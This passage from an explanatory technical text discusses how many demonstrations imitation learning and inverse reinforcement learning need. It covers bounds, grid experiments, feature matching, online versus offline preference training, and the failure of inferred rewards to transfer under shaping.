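If the right action in a state is the same at every step, the cloner can use one table for the whole episode, and a visit at any step fills that state's entry. The earlier argument then applies to whole trips, with p as the share of trips that include a particular state. The chance that a new trip includes any state missing from all N recordings is at most 0.37 × S/N. The robot behaves exactly like the demonstrator until it reaches such a state, and afterwards it can lose at most H. Its regret is therefore at most 0.37 × SH/N, with one factor of H instead of two.

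Using the same policy at every step removes the factor that Foster and colleagues traced to learning a separate policy for each step. This isn't always possible, because the best action can depend on how many steps are left. For example, a robot with two steps left may have to cross mud that it should avoid when it has more time.

#### What a known map changes

An imitator that knows the transition probabilities can plan a way back after a mistake. Rajaraman and colleagues' method, like replay estimation, splits the recordings in half. It copies the demonstrator wherever the first half shows what to do. It uses the second half only for trips that enter other states, where it tries to match the demonstrator's visits.

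This reduces the bound to order SH^(3/2)/N. The total probability m of trips that enter a missing state is at most about SH/N. Using N recordings to estimate how that probability is spread over S states leaves an error of order √(Sm/N), which is S√H/N when m = SH/N. Summing over H steps gives SH^(3/2)/N. Plain visit matching has m = 1, which gives the slower rate of H√(S/N).

On the 9 × 9 grid, with H = 16, knowing the map lowers the bound by a factor of 4. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that H^(3/2) is the best possible dependence on the horizon when there are at least three states. It also shows that knowing the demonstrator is optimal becomes useful when the map is known. For three-state problems that give a reward only at the end, this knowledge removes the bound's dependence on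 the horizon, apart from logarithmic factors.

Knowing the transitions does not remove the factor S. Suppose each state is a room with no exit, and only the demonstrator's action earns a reward there. A robot that starts in a room missing from the recordings has to guess for the whole episode, and knowing the transitions does not help because it cannot leave. The 2020 paper uses this example to prove that regret can be of order SH/N even when the transitions are known.

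### Counting states in reward inference

A learned reward lets an imitator plan from unfamiliar cells, but several bounds for inverse reinforcement learning grow with the number of states, some faster than the bounds for cloning. These bounds apply to different kinds of data, and much of that data is about the environment rather than the demonstrator.

#### Finding one reward

Komanduru and Honorio (2021) proved in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can need on the order of n log n samples in a world with n states. The learner already knows that the best policy always takes the first of two actions, but it doesn't know where the second action leads. It has to find a reward, depending only on the state, that makes this policy optimal.

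The proof uses n possible worlds that differ only in the effects of the second action. For each world, there is a reward that makes the first action best in that world and no other. Telling the worlds apart takes information proportional to log n, and they are so similar that each observed move provides only about 1/n. These observed moves are the "samples", and they all come from one long trajectory. Recordings of the demonstrator would not help tell the worlds apart, because the demonstrator never takes the second action.

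The bound is also small. Taken literally, the formula implies that any method fails at least half the time when given 36 or fewer observed moves in a world of 81 states, or 132 or fewer in a world of 225. The proof relies on the first action being only slightly better than the second, by a margin that shrinks roughly as n^(−1.5). In tests with seven states and seven actions, several standard methods failed more than half the time when the number of observed moves was near or below the corresponding bound.

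#### Finding every reward

A learner needs far more data to estimate the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward that would make the demonstrator's policy optimal. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) proved a lower bound of order

(H³SA / ε²) × (S + log(1/δ)),

where A is the number of actions, ε is the permitted error in any reward and δ is the permitted chance of failure. This learner also knows the demonstrator's policy. It can pick any state, action and step and observe one random next state, and the bound counts these queries.

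The number of states, S, appears twice in the bound. There are HSA combinations of step, state and action, and for each one the learner must estimate the probabilities of up to S next states, which takes a number of queries proportional to S. It needs the full distribution because the set includes rewards that depend on exactly the probabilities it has misjudged. At 95% confidence log(1/δ) is only 3, so going from 25 states to 225 multiplies the bound by about 70. Querying every combination equally often matches the bound up to logarithmic factors.

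The second factor of S comes from the requirement to get every reward right. Metelli and colleagues note that earlier methods, which were judged only on a chosen pair of reference rewards, needed a number of samples proportional to S.

Neither lower bound applies to the learners in the 2016 grid study, because those learners had the transition probabilities. Both papers assume a known policy, and a learner with both the policy and the transition probabilities would need no samples.

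#### Removing the number of states

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?*, asked whether the amount of data a learner needs could depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. They studied linear Markov decision processes, in which d known features describe each state-action pair, and the reward and the probability of each next state are both weighted sums of those features.

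Even with this structure, learning the feasible reward set can take a number of demonstrator samples proportional to S. This is true even if the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner can ask about any state. The features describe the environment, but the set also depends on what the demonstrator does in each state, and one unseen action can rule out rewards that all the others allow. If the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy, this dependence on S disappears, and the learner needs at most on the order of H⁵d²/ε² practice episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ.

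Lazzati and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test of the feasible set with a measure of how well a reward fits, to avoid assuming a known policy. In their example, someone chooses a muffin worth 1 over a cake worth 0.99 and a bad soup worth −1. A candidate reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake makes this choice suboptimal by 0.01, while one that swaps the muffin and the soup makes it suboptimal by 2. The feasible set excludes both candidates, although the first is almost right.

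The CATY-IRL algorithm estimates how much worse the demonstrator does than the best policy under a candidate reward, and accepts the reward if the gap is small enough. This estimate requires the demonstrator's average feature values rather than its action in every state, so the number of samples no longer depends on S.

| Task | Data counted | Growth with the number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Find one reward, policy known (Komanduru and Honorio) | observed moves | S log S |
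| Find every reward, policy known (Metelli and colleagues) | queries about next states | S² |
| Find every reward in a linear process (Lazzati and colleagues) | demonstrator samples | S |
| Test a given reward in a linear process (Lazzati and colleagues) | recordings and practice episodes | none |
| Test a given reward, states listed in a table (Lazzati and colleagues) | practice episodes | S² |

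The last row shows that the new test removes the dependence on the number of states only if a short list of features describes the transitions. The navigation grids have no such list. When the robot can slip, its moves from a cell give different mixtures of the neighbouring cells, and expressing all these mixtures as weighted sums takes at least one feature per cell. On the 9 × 9 grid, d would therefore be at least 81. The study's seven features cannot serve as this list because they describe costs rather than movement.

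#### Later results

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that its bound can use the number of states reachable within the effective horizon instead of the total number of states. With a discount rate of 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps. A robot starting from a fixed cell can reach at most 221 cells in that time, even on an infinite grid.

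*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) counts only the states that the demonstrator visits. If there are K such states and each appears on at least a fraction p of trips, the chance that N recorded trips miss at least one state is at most K(1 − p)^N. The number of recordings needed therefore depends much more on how often the rarest state appears than on how many states there are. With 40 states and p = 5%, 131 recordings are enough for 95% confidence that none is missed. With 400 states and the same p, 176 are enough. If p also falls to 0.5%, as it might when the same trips spread over more states, the number rises to about 1,800.

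Suppose an imitator knows the transitions, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and different weights always lead to different behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the number of recordings the imitator needs then depends on the features rather than the number of states, and that the recordings don't need to cover the states. This holds even when the states are continuous.

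### Near-ties on a larger grid

The learners in the 2016 study estimated seven weights on every grid, and each recording covered a longer trip on larger grids. Their loss still rose with grid size. Part of the rise comes from summing the loss over a longer horizon, but larger grids also have more routes with nearly the same cost.

A 9 × 9 grid has 12,870 shortest routes between opposite corners, one for each ordering of eight moves up and eight across. Wherever a route goes up and then across, swapping the two moves replaces one cell with another. If the two cells have almost the same cost, a small error in the weights can reverse the choice between them.

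| Side of the grid | 5 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest corner-to-corner routes | 70 | 12,870 | about 40 million |
| Average number of turns in such a route | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Chance of copying the whole route if each turn has a 3% chance of being wrong | 89% | 78% | 65% |

The last row makes the simplifying assumption that the turns are independent. A wrong turn of this kind puts the imitator only 1.4 cells from the demonstrator for one step, but small errors in the weights can also switch the imitator to a different route. Suppose route A has totals of 6 and 3 on two features, and route B has totals of 4 and 6. With true weights of 0.5 and 0.35, the cost is 4.05 for A and 4.10 for B. If the imitator estimates the weights as 0.52 and 0.34, it calculates costs of 4.14 for A and 4.12 for B, so it takes B. If A and B run along opposite edges of the 9 × 9 grid and moves are deterministic,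 the imitation loss rises from 0 to 8, but the regret is only 0.05.

Hidden costs, which can tip the same near-ties, are more likely to be the main problem than errors in the weights. Going from 50 to 300 training trajectories should reduce the random error in the weights by a factor of about 2.4, but the loss that Chen and colleagues measured hardly changed. However, if the researchers ran this comparison only on the 9 × 9 base grid, as the design suggests, weight errors could still matter more on the largest grid.

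### Cycles that no demonstrator uses

Maximum-entropy learners also have a problem that Chen and colleagues call cycle sensitivity. They divide each path's weight, exp(−cost), by the sum of all paths' weights, including those of paths that loop before reaching the target. Each extra lap raises a path's cost, but the number of possible paths may also grow with the number of laps.

In the example from the 2016 paper, a robot starts in one room, passes through a middle room and ends in a third, where it stays. Two identical side rooms open off the middle one. The robot can visit either of them and come back as often as it likes before moving on. Let C₀ be the cost of the direct path and C₁ the cost of one detour, which includes returning to the middle room. There are 2 paths with one detour, 4 with two and 2ⁱ with i detours, so the sum is

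e^(−C₀) × (1 + 2e^(−C₁) + 4e^(−2C₁) + …).

Each term is 2e^(−C₁) times the one before. The sum is finite only if this ratio is below 1, so C₁ must be greater than ln 2 (about 0.69). The learner therefore cannot use a detour cost of 0.5, even if that is the true cost and no demonstrator ever enters a side room.

Costs above the limit can also give odd predictions. The probability of the direct path is 1 − 2e^(−C₁), which is 26% when a detour costs 1 and 73% when it costs 2. If every demonstrator takes the direct path, the learner keeps raising the detour cost to fit the demonstrations. The learner computes costs from features, so this can also raise the cost of other rooms that share those features. Chen and colleagues point out that removing an irrelevant cycle can also change the inferred cost drastically.

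The limit depends on how the world is divided into states. Any positive detour penalty would be enough with one side room, but with ten identical side rooms the penalty would have to exceed ln 10 (about 2.3), even though the robot has no new kind of place to go.

Larger grids contain more cycles. If every cell has the same penalty, the target is in a corner and the episode has no time limit, the sum over paths is finite only when the penalty per cell is above about 1.2 on a 5 × 5 grid, 1.3 on a 9 × 9 grid and 1.4 on a 15 × 15 grid. The threshold rises because a smaller share of the cells lies along a wall, where the robot has fewer moves to choose from.

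A fixed horizon keeps the sum finite, but the wandering paths still take up probability. In the example with two side rooms and a detour cost of 0.5, the direct path has a probability of about 10% if there is time for five detours and 3% if there is time for ten.

Margin planning avoids cycle sensitivity because it searches for the lowest-cost alternative, and repeating a cycle always adds to a route's total when costs are positive. The adversarial learner avoids it by mixing only policies that compete with the demonstrated one. Cycle sensitivity therefore cannot explain why the loss rose with grid size in the 2016 experiment, which tested only these two methods.

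## How many demonstrations an inferred objective needs

In the 2016 grid study, Chen and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 50, 100, 150, 200 and 300 trajectories, and the imitation loss hardly changed. They attribute this to the efficiency of methods that estimate the demonstrator's cost function. This is plausible, since such a learner has only seven weights to estimate, but the loss could have stayed flat for other reasons that this experiment could not rule out.

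### Estimating a short list of averages

The argument that an imitator can learn from few demonstrations goes back to Abbeel and Ng. Their imitator has to match the demonstrator's average feature totals, so it needs enough demonstrations to estimate those averages. It doesn't have to find the true reward weights.

Suppose there are k features, each between 0 and 1. Averaging each feature over the steps of a trip turns one recording into k numbers between 0 and 1. (Abbeel and Ng give later steps less weight, which doesn't affect the argument.) Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent numbers of this kind is likely to be from its true value:

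P(error in one feature > τ) ≤ 2e^(−2τ²m).

The chance that at least one of the k features is off by more than τ is at most k times this. Setting 2k·e^(−2τ²m) equal to the permitted chance of failure δ and solving for m gives

m = log(2k/δ) / (2τ²).

These are the numbers of recordings for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05):

| Features | Every average within 0.2 | Within 0.1 | Within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
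| 7 | about 70 | about 280 | about 1,130 |
| 64 | about 100 | about 390 | about 1,570 |
| 1,000 | about 130 | about 530 | about 2,120 |

The number of demonstrations needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features, k. Halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula.

If the imitator reproduces the estimated averages exactly, and the sizes of the true weights add up to at most 1, its reward per step is within τ of the demonstrator's. The theorem that Abbeel and Ng proved requires more data:

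m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

where γ is the discount rate and ε(1 − γ) is the permitted regret per step. For seven features and a regret of 0.1 per step, this is about 7,900 recordings instead of 280. The difference is a factor of 4k, or 28. The 4 comes from reserving half of the permitted error for the planning procedure, which matches the averages only approximately. The k appears because that procedure measures the distance across all features together, so small errors in many features can add up.

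Neither formula predicts a flat curve between 50 and 300 recordings. Under the first, the guaranteed error bound for seven features falls from 0.24 to 0.10 over that range. In the grid study the weights also added up to about 3.5 on average, which makes the possible error in cost per step 3.5 times as large. The real errors were probably much smaller, because Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for features that equal 1 throughout half of the trips and 0 throughout the rest. If a feature took an independent value between 0 and 1 in each cell, its average over a ten-step trip would vary much less. The typical error with 50 recordings would then be about 0.013, so more data could improve it only slightly.

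### Sixty-four features for 16,384 cells

Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 × 128 grid, where 30% of moves failed and sent the robot in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 × 16 cells and gave the learner one feature per block. Each block had a 10% chance of containing a reward, so about six did. The demonstrator was optimal, and the number of recordings ranged from 1 to 100,000.

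| Learner | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 64 averages | close to the demonstrator after a few recordings |
| Feature matching, told which blocks have rewards | about 6 averages | needs fewer recordings still |
| Direct copying | an action for each of 16,384 cells | needs far more recordings |
| One rule per block | the demonstrator's usual action, or mix of actions, in each of 64 blocks | beats direct copying at first, but never reaches the demonstrator's level |

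The learner in the last row also has few things to estimate, but it fails because the right move often differs between cells in the same block, so no policy that treats those cells alike is good enough. A short description reduces the data needed only if it can express what the demonstrator is doing. Describing each block as a whole works for the rewards, which were constant within each block, but not for the demonstrator's actions, which varied.

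Feature matching had two advantages in this comparison. It planned with the exact transition probabilities, which the copying methods did not use. Its score also came from the best policy in the set it returned, and choosing that policy requires the true reward or a person's judgement.

With 64 features and a permitted regret of 0.1 per step, the theorem requires about 100,000 recordings, far more than this case needs. One reason is that the robot is always in exactly one block, so the 64 averages add up to 1 and cannot all be badly wrong. After m recordings, the typical distance between the estimated and true averages is then at most 1/√m for any number of blocks, or 0.1 after 100 recordings.

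In a driving simulation, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute recording for each of five driving styles. One style was to hit as many cars as possible. The demonstrator was colliding with another car 11.7% of the time, and the imitator 13.3%. Their lane use matched less closely, with the demonstrator spending 47% of its time in the middle lane and the imitator 32%. Nobody had specified a true reward for these styles, so the researchers couldn't calculate regret, and they chose each policy by inspecting the candidates.

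*Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2015) used a smaller version of the grid, with 16 × 16 cells divided into 64 blocks of 2 × 2. Each feature then covers 4 cells instead of 256, so the features simplify the problem much less. The learner had one demonstration and, by default, 20 unlabelled trajectories of unknown quality. It looked for a reward function that explained the demonstration and gave similar total rewards to similar trajectories, including the unlabelled ones.

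The extra, unlabelled recordings helped when enough of them came from a driver or robot with the demonstrator's own reward. In the main experiment, on a simulated highway, 15% was enough. When none did, the learner performed worse than with the demonstration alone, and adding more recordings lowered its performance further. The results on the grid were similar. Because Audiffren and colleagues varied the unlabelled recordings and not the demonstrations, their experiment doesn't show how performance improves with a second or tenth demonstration.

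### Other reasons for a flat curve

The smallest sample in the 2016 study, 50 recorded trips, was already large for the problem. Only the ratios between the seven weights matter, so the learner has six numbers to estimate and about eight trips for each. If the loss falls steeply with the first few trips, as it did on the 128 × 128 grid, the study's results would not show it.

Chen and colleagues changed the number of test tasks along with the number of training tasks. This makes the result for the smallest training set the least precise, though it doesn't bias the average loss. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across test tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.28 with 50 test tasks and ±0.11 with 300, so a real improvement of 0.2 could easily go unnoticed. Testing every learner on the same 300 tasks would have given a more precise comparison.

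Much of the loss would also remain however much data was added. The plot's vertical axis starts at 2. If the study divided distances by the diagonal of the grid, as seems likely, a loss of 2 means the two robots were 1.4 cells apart on average over all 16 steps. Slips and hidden costs account for some of that distance.

In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, if the true reward has a part ε(s) that the features don't describe, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to the largest value of |ε(s)|. This amount doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations.

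More recently, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied maximum-entropy learners whose rewards are weighted sums of features. They measured error as the divergence between the imitator's trips and the demonstrator's, and split it into the part that would remain with the best possible weights and the excess due to limited data. More recordings reduce only the excess, which falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recordings. Earlier results for inverse reinforcement learning gave 1/√n. The faster rate is possible because the divergence is nearly flat around the best weights, so halving an error in the weights cuts the excess to about a quarter.

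This theory covers neither the learners in the grid study nor their distance-based loss, but it illustrates how a large fixed error can hide learning. If the fixed part of the loss is 2.5 and the excess with 50 recordings is 0.3, more recordings can lower the total loss of 2.8 by at most 0.3.

| Excess falls as | Loss with 50 recordings | Loss with 300 recordings | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 2.80 | 2.62 | 6% |
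| 1/n | 2.80 | 2.55 | 9% |

In the second row, the learner has removed five sixths of its learning error, yet the curve would look almost flat.

A learner that ignored its data would also have a flat curve. For example, if it gave every cell the same cost, it would always take a shortest route to the target, and its loss would be the same after 300 recordings as after none. Margin planning seems to have been a less extreme case. More data hardly reduced its loss, although the adversarial learner achieved a lower loss with the same recordings. Margin planning had therefore stopped improving before it reached the lowest possible loss, so its flat curve is not a sign of efficiency. The adversarial learner may have been close to the minimum, but the study did not measure what the minimum was.

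Training the learner on 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations would help show how many it needs, especially if every version were tested on the same tasks and compared with a planner that knows the objective's true weights. An efficient learner's loss would fall quickly and then level off near the planner's. If it levelled off well above the planner's, the learner would have a problem that more demonstrations couldn't fix.

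### Small sets of rewards

Varying the number of candidate rewards is a more direct way to test the explanation. In the bounds that Li and colleagues compared, the number of demonstrations needed grows with log|R| for adversarial imitation and log|Π| for cloning, where R and Π are the sets of candidate rewards and policies. If R contains only one reward, the learner needs no demonstrations, because the objective is already given and the learner only has to train on it.

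They tested this on the 9 × 9 grid described earlier, where an online learner and a cloner shared a single recording. They divided the learner's reward table into blocks of n × n cells, with one value per block. In the third row below, each value is assumed to be either 0 or 1.

| Side of a block (n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of blocks | 81 | 25 | 9 | 9 |
| log\|R\| | 56 | 17 | 6 | 6 |

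With one value per cell, the online learner did about as well as the cloner. It did much better as the blocks grew, and its reward approached the best possible. This fits the theory, which predicts that the learner needs about nine times as many demonstrations with 81 blocks as with 9.

But larger blocks also make practice easier. The learner receives the invented reward anywhere inside a block it has marked as rewarding, so it can recover from a slip without returning to the exact cells in the recording. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of having fewer candidate rewards. Blocks of side 3 and side 4 divide the grid into the same number of pieces, so the size of R can't explain any difference between those two settings.

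Li and colleagues ran a second test on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with neural networks for the reward and the policy. They changed the size of one network at a time.

| Reward network | Policy network | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 units | 2 layers of 1,024 units | 4,170 |
| 2 layers of 128 units | 2 layers of 1,024 units | 4,110 |
| 1 layer of 256 units | 2 layers of 1,024 units | 4,125 |
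| 2 layers of 256 units | 2 layers of 256 units | 705 |

The demonstrator's total was 4,637. Li and colleagues say these results support the claim that the set of rewards is typically much simpler than the set of policies. The test shows that a small network was enough for the reward, but not how many demonstrations either network needs, because every run used 64.

The fall to 705 may not reflect the complexity of the policy. In the same paper, the cloner also used a policy network with two layers of 256 units and scored 2,697 on Walker2d, so a network of that size can represent a much better policy than the one that scored 705. The smaller network was probably harder to train by trial and error, which is a different problem from having too many policies to choose between.

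The results for the reward network are also ambiguous. If 64 demonstrations had been too few for the larger network, the theory suggests that a smaller one should have done better, but the smaller network's total was slightly lower. Perhaps 64 demonstrations were plenty for both, or perhaps a network's size doesn't reliably predict how much data it needs. The researchers would have to repeat the test with, say, 1, 4 and 16 demonstrations to find out.

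The paper's main comparison is closer to a test of data efficiency. With the same 64 demonstrations, the adversarial learner beat the cloner on all three simulated robots. On the most complex, a humanoid, the adversarial learner scored 5,816, the cloner 343 and the demonstrator 5,885. However, the adversarial learner also practised this task for about 90,000 steps, while the cloner had no practice. The adversarial learner's advantage could come from learning to recover from mistakes as well as from estimating something simpler.

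### Recognising a good route and finding one

Suppose a robot on a 9 × 9 grid with deterministic moves always takes a shortest route to the same unknown target. There are only 81 possible targets, but a table with one of four moves for each cell allows about 10⁴⁹ policies. One recording that ends at the target is enough to identify it, and a planner can then work out the moves from every other cell. Inferring a reward saves data here because it limits the learner to policies that head for one of the 81 targets, and a cloner with the same limit could do just as well.

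Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a general version of this. When moves are deterministic, fitting a reward by their maximum-entropy method gives the same answer as cloning restricted to the policies that some candidate reward would produce. When moves are random, the two agree only with unlimited data. Conversely, a learner can turn any set of policies into a set of rewards by using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. Inferring a reward from that set is then identical to ordinary cloning. Inferring a reward therefore has no advantage in itself, and any reduction in the number of demonstrations needed has to come from restricting the candidate rewards.

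*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) makes the same distinction for a learner that answers questions. It defines one problem in which the reward belongs to a known class and another in which the demonstrator's policy does, and counts the demonstrations needed for each. Suppose a question has a thousand correct answers and the demonstrator chooses among them out of habit. A learner that knows the reward belongs to a small class may be able to work out what makes an answer correct without modelling the habit.

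#### The same argument for language models

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used this idea to explain why online training of language models on human preferences often works better than offline training. Both methods use pairs of answers, labelled to show which one a person preferred. Offline training fits the language model directly to these choices. Online training first fits a reward model to them, then has the language model write new answers and trains it on the reward model's scores. Its advantage is puzzling because the extra steps add no new information about what people prefer.

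Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same result if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of functions and training finds the exact optimum. But when they compared the methods on a summarisation task, using the same starting model, preference data and optimiser for both, online training still performed better.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good answer is often easier to recognise than to produce. In their maze example, learning the reward only requires seeing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, whereas learning the policy directly requires data showing which direction is best in every cell. If training needs fewer examples to find simple functions, the reward model will be relatively simple, and online training will then search only the policies that are best for simple rewards. They proved that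 this is equivalent to offline training restricted to those policies, as long as the final step finds the exact best policy for the reward model.

Several of their results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the language model was about as good at picking out its best summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if recognising a good answer was as hard as producing one, and tested this in two ways:

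- With summaries of only two words, there is almost no planning to do, so the policy is nearly as simple as the reward. Online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- With a reward that counts words shared with a reference summary, in the same order, the reward model has to know the reference. A model that knows the reference could simply write it out. Online training brought no improvement.

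These tests also changed other things. Online training generated 25 summaries of each text and learned from the best and worst, and better summaries may be harder to find when each is only two words long. The preference labels for the two-word test also came from another language model, GPT-4o, because no human labels were available.

The explanation also works only if training favours simple functions even when a network could represent complicated ones. The usual theory counts the functions that a learner could choose, and Swamy and colleagues gave the reward model and the language model the same architecture, so counting predicts no difference in the data they need. Swamy and colleagues cite evidence that training does favour simple functions, but they also note that counting arguments of this kind often predict the behaviour of deep networks badly.

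Action values (the total reward expected after each action), like rewards, can be simpler than policies. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs a family of demonstrators whose values all fit a two-dimensional class of functions, while any set of policies that includes all these demonstrators must be exponentially large. Swamy and colleagues argue that action values are as hard to learn as policies, but their reasoning applies to maximum-entropy policies, for which each can be calculated directly from the other.

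Swamy and colleagues also tested how the advantage of online training depends on the amount of data. In principle, the advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because enough examples would determine the right policy everywhere. When they trained on progressively smaller fractions of the preference data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. They suggest that even the full dataset was far too small to determine the policy. That is consistent with their explanation, but a constant gap can't be used to estimate how many fewer examples are needed when the reward is simpler. The data were also comparisons between answers, so even a precise estimate would not apply directly to demonstrations.

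## When a learned objective works in a new environment

A simple reward can reduce the number of demonstrations an imitator needs, but many people infer rewards so that they can reuse them where the demonstrator's actions would no longer work. A planner using an inferred reward can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly in the training environment and still choose poor actions once the transitions change. Part of this failure comes from estimation error, which more demonstrations reduce. The rest arises because different rewards can explain the behaviour equally well, and more demonstrations from the training environment cannot distinguish between them.

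### Copying a more capable robot

In their 2016 grid study, Chen and colleagues ran two tests in which the imitator's environment differed from the demonstrator's. In the first, the demonstrator's moves were deterministic and the imitator's matching probability was 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5. In the second, the imitator had to walk around 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 obstacles that the demonstrator could ignore. The adversarial learner had a lower loss than margin planning in both tests.

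The adversarial game needs little change when the demonstrator and imitator are different robots. The adversary's model of the demonstrator uses the demonstrator's transition probabilities, and the imitator plans its response using its own transition probabilities. However, the researchers had to give the learner both sets of probabilities, so it never had to learn that it would slip or where the obstacles were. The tests therefore show that the method can allow for a known difference between two robots, but not that a learned reward still works in a new environment that nobody has described to the learner.

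The score also measures closeness to the demonstrator, not success at the task. An imitator that keeps slipping therefore scores lower, even if it has learned exactly where to go.

With obstacles, staying close to the demonstrator can conflict with reaching the target. Suppose the target is one cell to the right of the start, behind a wall that the demonstrator steps over. The imitator can get there only by going four cells up, one across and four down. During this detour, its distances from the demonstrator add up to about 21 cells. If the imitator can wait beside the wall instead, it stays one cell away for all 16 steps, a total of 16, so its loss is lower even though it never reaches the target.

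### A bonus without its penalty

A planner that reuses an inferred reward would try to reach the target, but it faces a different problem, called reward shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. A step into a state with a high potential earns a bonus, and the step out of it takes the bonus back. Over an endless trip the additions come to −Φ(start), whatever route the robot takes, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

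Suppose a robot chooses between two actions, with a discount factor of 0.9. L gives a reward of 0 and leads to state X, while R gives a reward of 1 and leads to state Z. All later rewards are 0. If X has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, L earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving X one step later brings a penalty of 10, which is discounted to 9 at the time of the choice.

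| | Value of L | Value of R | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | R |
| Shaped reward, L leads to X | 9 − 9 = 0 | 1 | R |
| Shaped reward, L leads to Y | 9 | 1 | L |

In the last row, the environment has changed so that L leads to Y. The bonus is still attached to L, but the penalty is at X, where the robot no longer goes, so the planner picks L even though its true reward is zero.

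Even unlimited recordings from the first environment would not have prevented this. L has the same value there under the true and shaped rewards, and so does R, so an optimal demonstrator would behave the same way under both rewards, as would a Boltzmann demonstrator. The shaping would be harmless if the learner knew that the 9 was for arriving at X and not for choosing L, because the 9 would then disappear when L led elsewhere. But as long as L always leads to X, the learner can't tell from the recordings which of these the 9 is for.

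Skalse and Abate proved that this problem affects all the standard models of behaviour. Even if the model is correct, the inferred reward may have the wrong optimal policies after the transitions or the discount factor change. The earlier example with a slightly wrong discount factor also relied on shaping. Changing only the starting state doesn't cause this problem, because the theory already requires the reward to explain what the demonstrator would do in every state.

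### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to rule out rewards that depend on the action. The learner then has to give L and R the same reward in the starting state, so it can't attach a bonus to L alone. The 2016 study's learners already had this restriction, since their costs came from the features of cells.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018) builds the restriction into the classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour from the imitator's. The classifier has two parts, a reward g(s) and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s). The shaping term absorbs the bonuses and penalties during training, and the planner then uses only g.

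With deterministic moves, they proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if training succeeds and two conditions hold. First, the true reward must depend only on the state, which excludes a demonstrator who cares about the effort of each action. Second, if we call two states linked when the robot can reach either of them in one step from some third state, chains of links must connect every state to every other.

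A chessboard shows why the links matter. Suppose a robot must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. From any square it can move only to squares of the other colour, so no chain links black to white. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner could add 9 to the reward on every white square and subtract 10 from the reward on every black one without changing the robot's behaviour. But a new robot that could stand still would stop on a white square and collect the extra 9 at every step. If the first robot had sometimes stayed in place, for example by bumping into a wall, the squares would have been linked and the altered reward would not have fitted its behaviour.

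Fu and colleagues also state a version of the theorem for random transitions, but in that setting the linking condition is too weak. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a two-state world, constructed for another purpose, that meets the condition and still leaves the reward ambiguous. Only state 1 gives a reward. Whatever the robot does, it goes to state 0 with a probability of 75% and to state 1 otherwise. Either state can follow, so they are linked. But the actions make no difference, so the demonstrator acts the same way whether the reward in state 1 is 1 or -1. A state-only reward with the wrong sign therefore fits the demonstrations perfectly. If a new robot can choose to stay in state 1, a planner using this reward will make it leave whenever possible.

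A sufficient condition must account for how much the actions change the outcome, as well as which outcomes are possible. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives one based on a matrix, which is built by subtracting each action's table of transition probabilities from that of a reference action and stacking the results. With S states, the matrix must have rank S − 1, meaning that it contains S − 1 independent rows. In the two-state world every difference is zero, so the rank is 0 instead of the required 1.

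#### The 2018 transfer tests

Fu and colleagues tested their method on two changed environments. In a small maze, the route to the goal went around the left side of a wall in training and the right side in the test. In the other task, they disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to run forwards. The scores are averages over five runs.

| What the test robot used | Maze | Ant |
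|---|---|---|
| State-only reward | −8.8 | 130 |
| Reward that could depend on actions | −31.2 | −41 |
| Policy copied from training by Ho and Ermon's method | −29.9 | −59 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 316 |

In the maze, the action-dependent reward encouraged the robot to follow the old path into the wall. The ant with the state-only reward turned round to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a movement not in the recordings. It still scored far less than an ant trained on the true reward.

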